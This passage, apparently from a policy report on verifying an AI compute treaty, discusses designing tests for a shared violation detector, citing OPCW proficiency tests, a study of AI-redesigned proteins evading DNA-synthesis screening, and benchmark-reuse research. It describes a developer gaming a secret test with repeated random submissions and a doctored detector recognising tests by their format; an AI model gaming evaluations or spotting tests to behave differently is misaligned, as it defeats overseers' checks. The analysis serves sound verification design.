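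The OPCW requires a designated laboratory to have three A's, or two A's and a B, in its last three tests (*Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples*, 2026). Four of the 29 approved laboratories were suspended. The OPCW penalizes a false accusation more heavily than a miss. A laboratory can miss one chemical and keep its status, but it gets an F if it reports a chemical that is not there (OPCW, 2025).

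Publishing the answers does not ruin the next test, because the OPCW can use different chemicals. Blum and Mamidanna (2014) note in *Analytical chemistry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the number of reportable chemicals is unlimited and that some chemicals used in the tests are missing from every database. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds* counts 376 added chemicals over 55 tests, or about seven a test.

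Seven chemicals are enough to expose a weak laboratory but far too few to prove a low miss rate. Even if the results were independent, identifying all seven would leave a 95 percent upper limit of about 35 percent on the miss rate. Three perfect tests in a row would lower that limit to about 13 percent. The OPCW can accept this uncertainty partly because it sends important samples to at least two laboratories.

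States could test a shared detector in a similar way. A neutral laboratory would run some otherwise banned jobs under a treaty exemption, along with some lawful ones, and submit the meter readings under code numbers. Neither state would know which readings came from which kind of job until the detector had judged them all. The states could then publish everything and use the old readings for training. They would have to trust the laboratory to keep the answers from both sides and to invent good disguises for the banned jobs. The laboratory would know only its own disguises, so the results would not measure how well the detector caught one that a state had kept secret.

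A test's format can also give clues that it is a test. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes tests in which each sample came with a clean one, marked as such, for comparison. In a real case, the laboratory would receive three unmarked containers. The safest course for a detector is to mix test readings with those from real inspections, so that neither a doctored detector nor its operators can recognise the test.

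### Tiered access to hazardous tests

Some test data is dangerous whoever holds it, yet other scientists need it to check the results and improve on them. Wittmann and colleagues faced this problem in a 2025 study in *Science*, for which they worked with four DNA-synthesis companies. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the companies' screening software no longer recognised the DNA orders for them. The researchers worked in secret for ten months while they and the companies developed fixes, and published only after the companies had widely adopted them. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page about the study, reports that the updated software was much better at flagging the altered proteins.

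The researchers consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations about how much to publish. Some wanted everything made public so that others could repeat the work, and others wanted to hold material back. The researchers settled on an arrangement in which IBBIS controls access to the data and software:

- Applicants give their identity, their employer and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them.
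- The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, from summaries up to sensitive data and working software.
- Approved users sign an agreement that includes a promise of secrecy.
- IBBIS can release material more widely once the danger has passed, and another trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft says that an endowment pays for the programme indefinitely.

This lets independent specialists examine the test itself, which an enclave that releases only a score does not. But the protection depends on the committee's judgement and on each user's honesty and computer security. Neither a signature nor the threat of a lawsuit would deter an intelligence agency, and nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked.

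Tiered access therefore suits secrets that both rivals want to keep from others, such as a test of knowledge about biological weapons. It doesn't suit a recording of State A's best disguise, because State B's qualified experts are the people State A most wants to exclude. The states could still adapt the idea by publishing the error rates, describing the kinds of violations to approved experts from both sides, and leaving the recordings in the sealed room.

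### How often the states can reuse a test

A test can become less reliable with use even if nobody reads it, because each score reveals something about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies this problem in machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many entries and receive a score for each. In a simple attack, a dishonest developer submits a detector that labels readings at random but always gives the same reading the same label. The developer keeps the detector if it scores above 50 percent and reverses all its answers if it scores below. After many rounds, the developer combines these detectors into one that gives each reading the majority label.

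Each detector agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. On a test of 300 readings, half of them violations, the expected scores are as follows:

| Random detectors submitted | Combined detector's score on the test | Score on new readings |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 50% |
| 300 | 79% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt proposed releasing a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeating the old score. In the worst case, the error in ordinary scoring grows with the square root of the number of entries, $k$. With their method, it grows no faster than $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, where $n$ is the size of the test, so this limit is only slightly higher for a million entries than for a thousand.

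The same reasoning shows how much larger a treaty test must be if the states want to reuse it. If they release only "pass" or "fail", require zero misses, and stop at the first pass, every earlier answer is "fail", which can't help developers choose among different next versions. The states then only have to allow for a lucky pass on any of $k$ attempts, so the test needs about $(3+\ln k)/0.01$ violations. If they release more detailed results, each bit of information could double the number of detectors the developers might end up with, which adds about 70 violations to the test.

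| What the developers learn from earlier tests | Violations needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first test) | 300 |
| "Fail", up to nine times | 530 |
| "Fail", up to 99 times | 760 |
| 10 bits, such as one exact score out of 1,000 | 990 |
| 100 bits | 7,200 |

These are worst-case figures, and honest developers usually do much less damage. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites a review of more than a hundred competitions that found little sign of serious overfitting to the test. But the paper also shows that this may not hold when a test reports several scores at once. In its attacks on four language-model benchmarks, scores were off by about 8 percentage points when the attacker received feedback on separate tasks, compared with 4 when the attacker received only an overall score. (These are averages of the gap that nine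 in ten attacks stayed below.) With feedback on separate tasks, 95 percent of the time the attacker's model finished first on the reused test but not on new questions.

Treaty partners would be tempted to ask for this kind of detail, such as separate miss rates for each disguise and each type of chip. But Allouah and Duchi's attacks needed thousands of submissions, and two states could limit themselves to a few a year. Competition organisers have been less careful. By 2024, those of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 secret tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026).

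The usual precaution is to keep more than one test. *NitiBench+*, a benchmark on Thai law, has a public part, a secret part for scoring, and 672 questions in reserve in case the secret part leaks. Models score almost the same on the public and secret parts, so a model that does much better on the public part has probably trained on it. The states could compare the detector's scores on published and secret staged examples in the same way.

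A reserve is expensive when every example is a banned training run. Three separate tests of 300 independent violations each would take 900 runs, and the states would have to replace them as chips and methods changed. If the tests gave only pass-or-fail results, a single test of 530 violations could serve for ten attempts instead.
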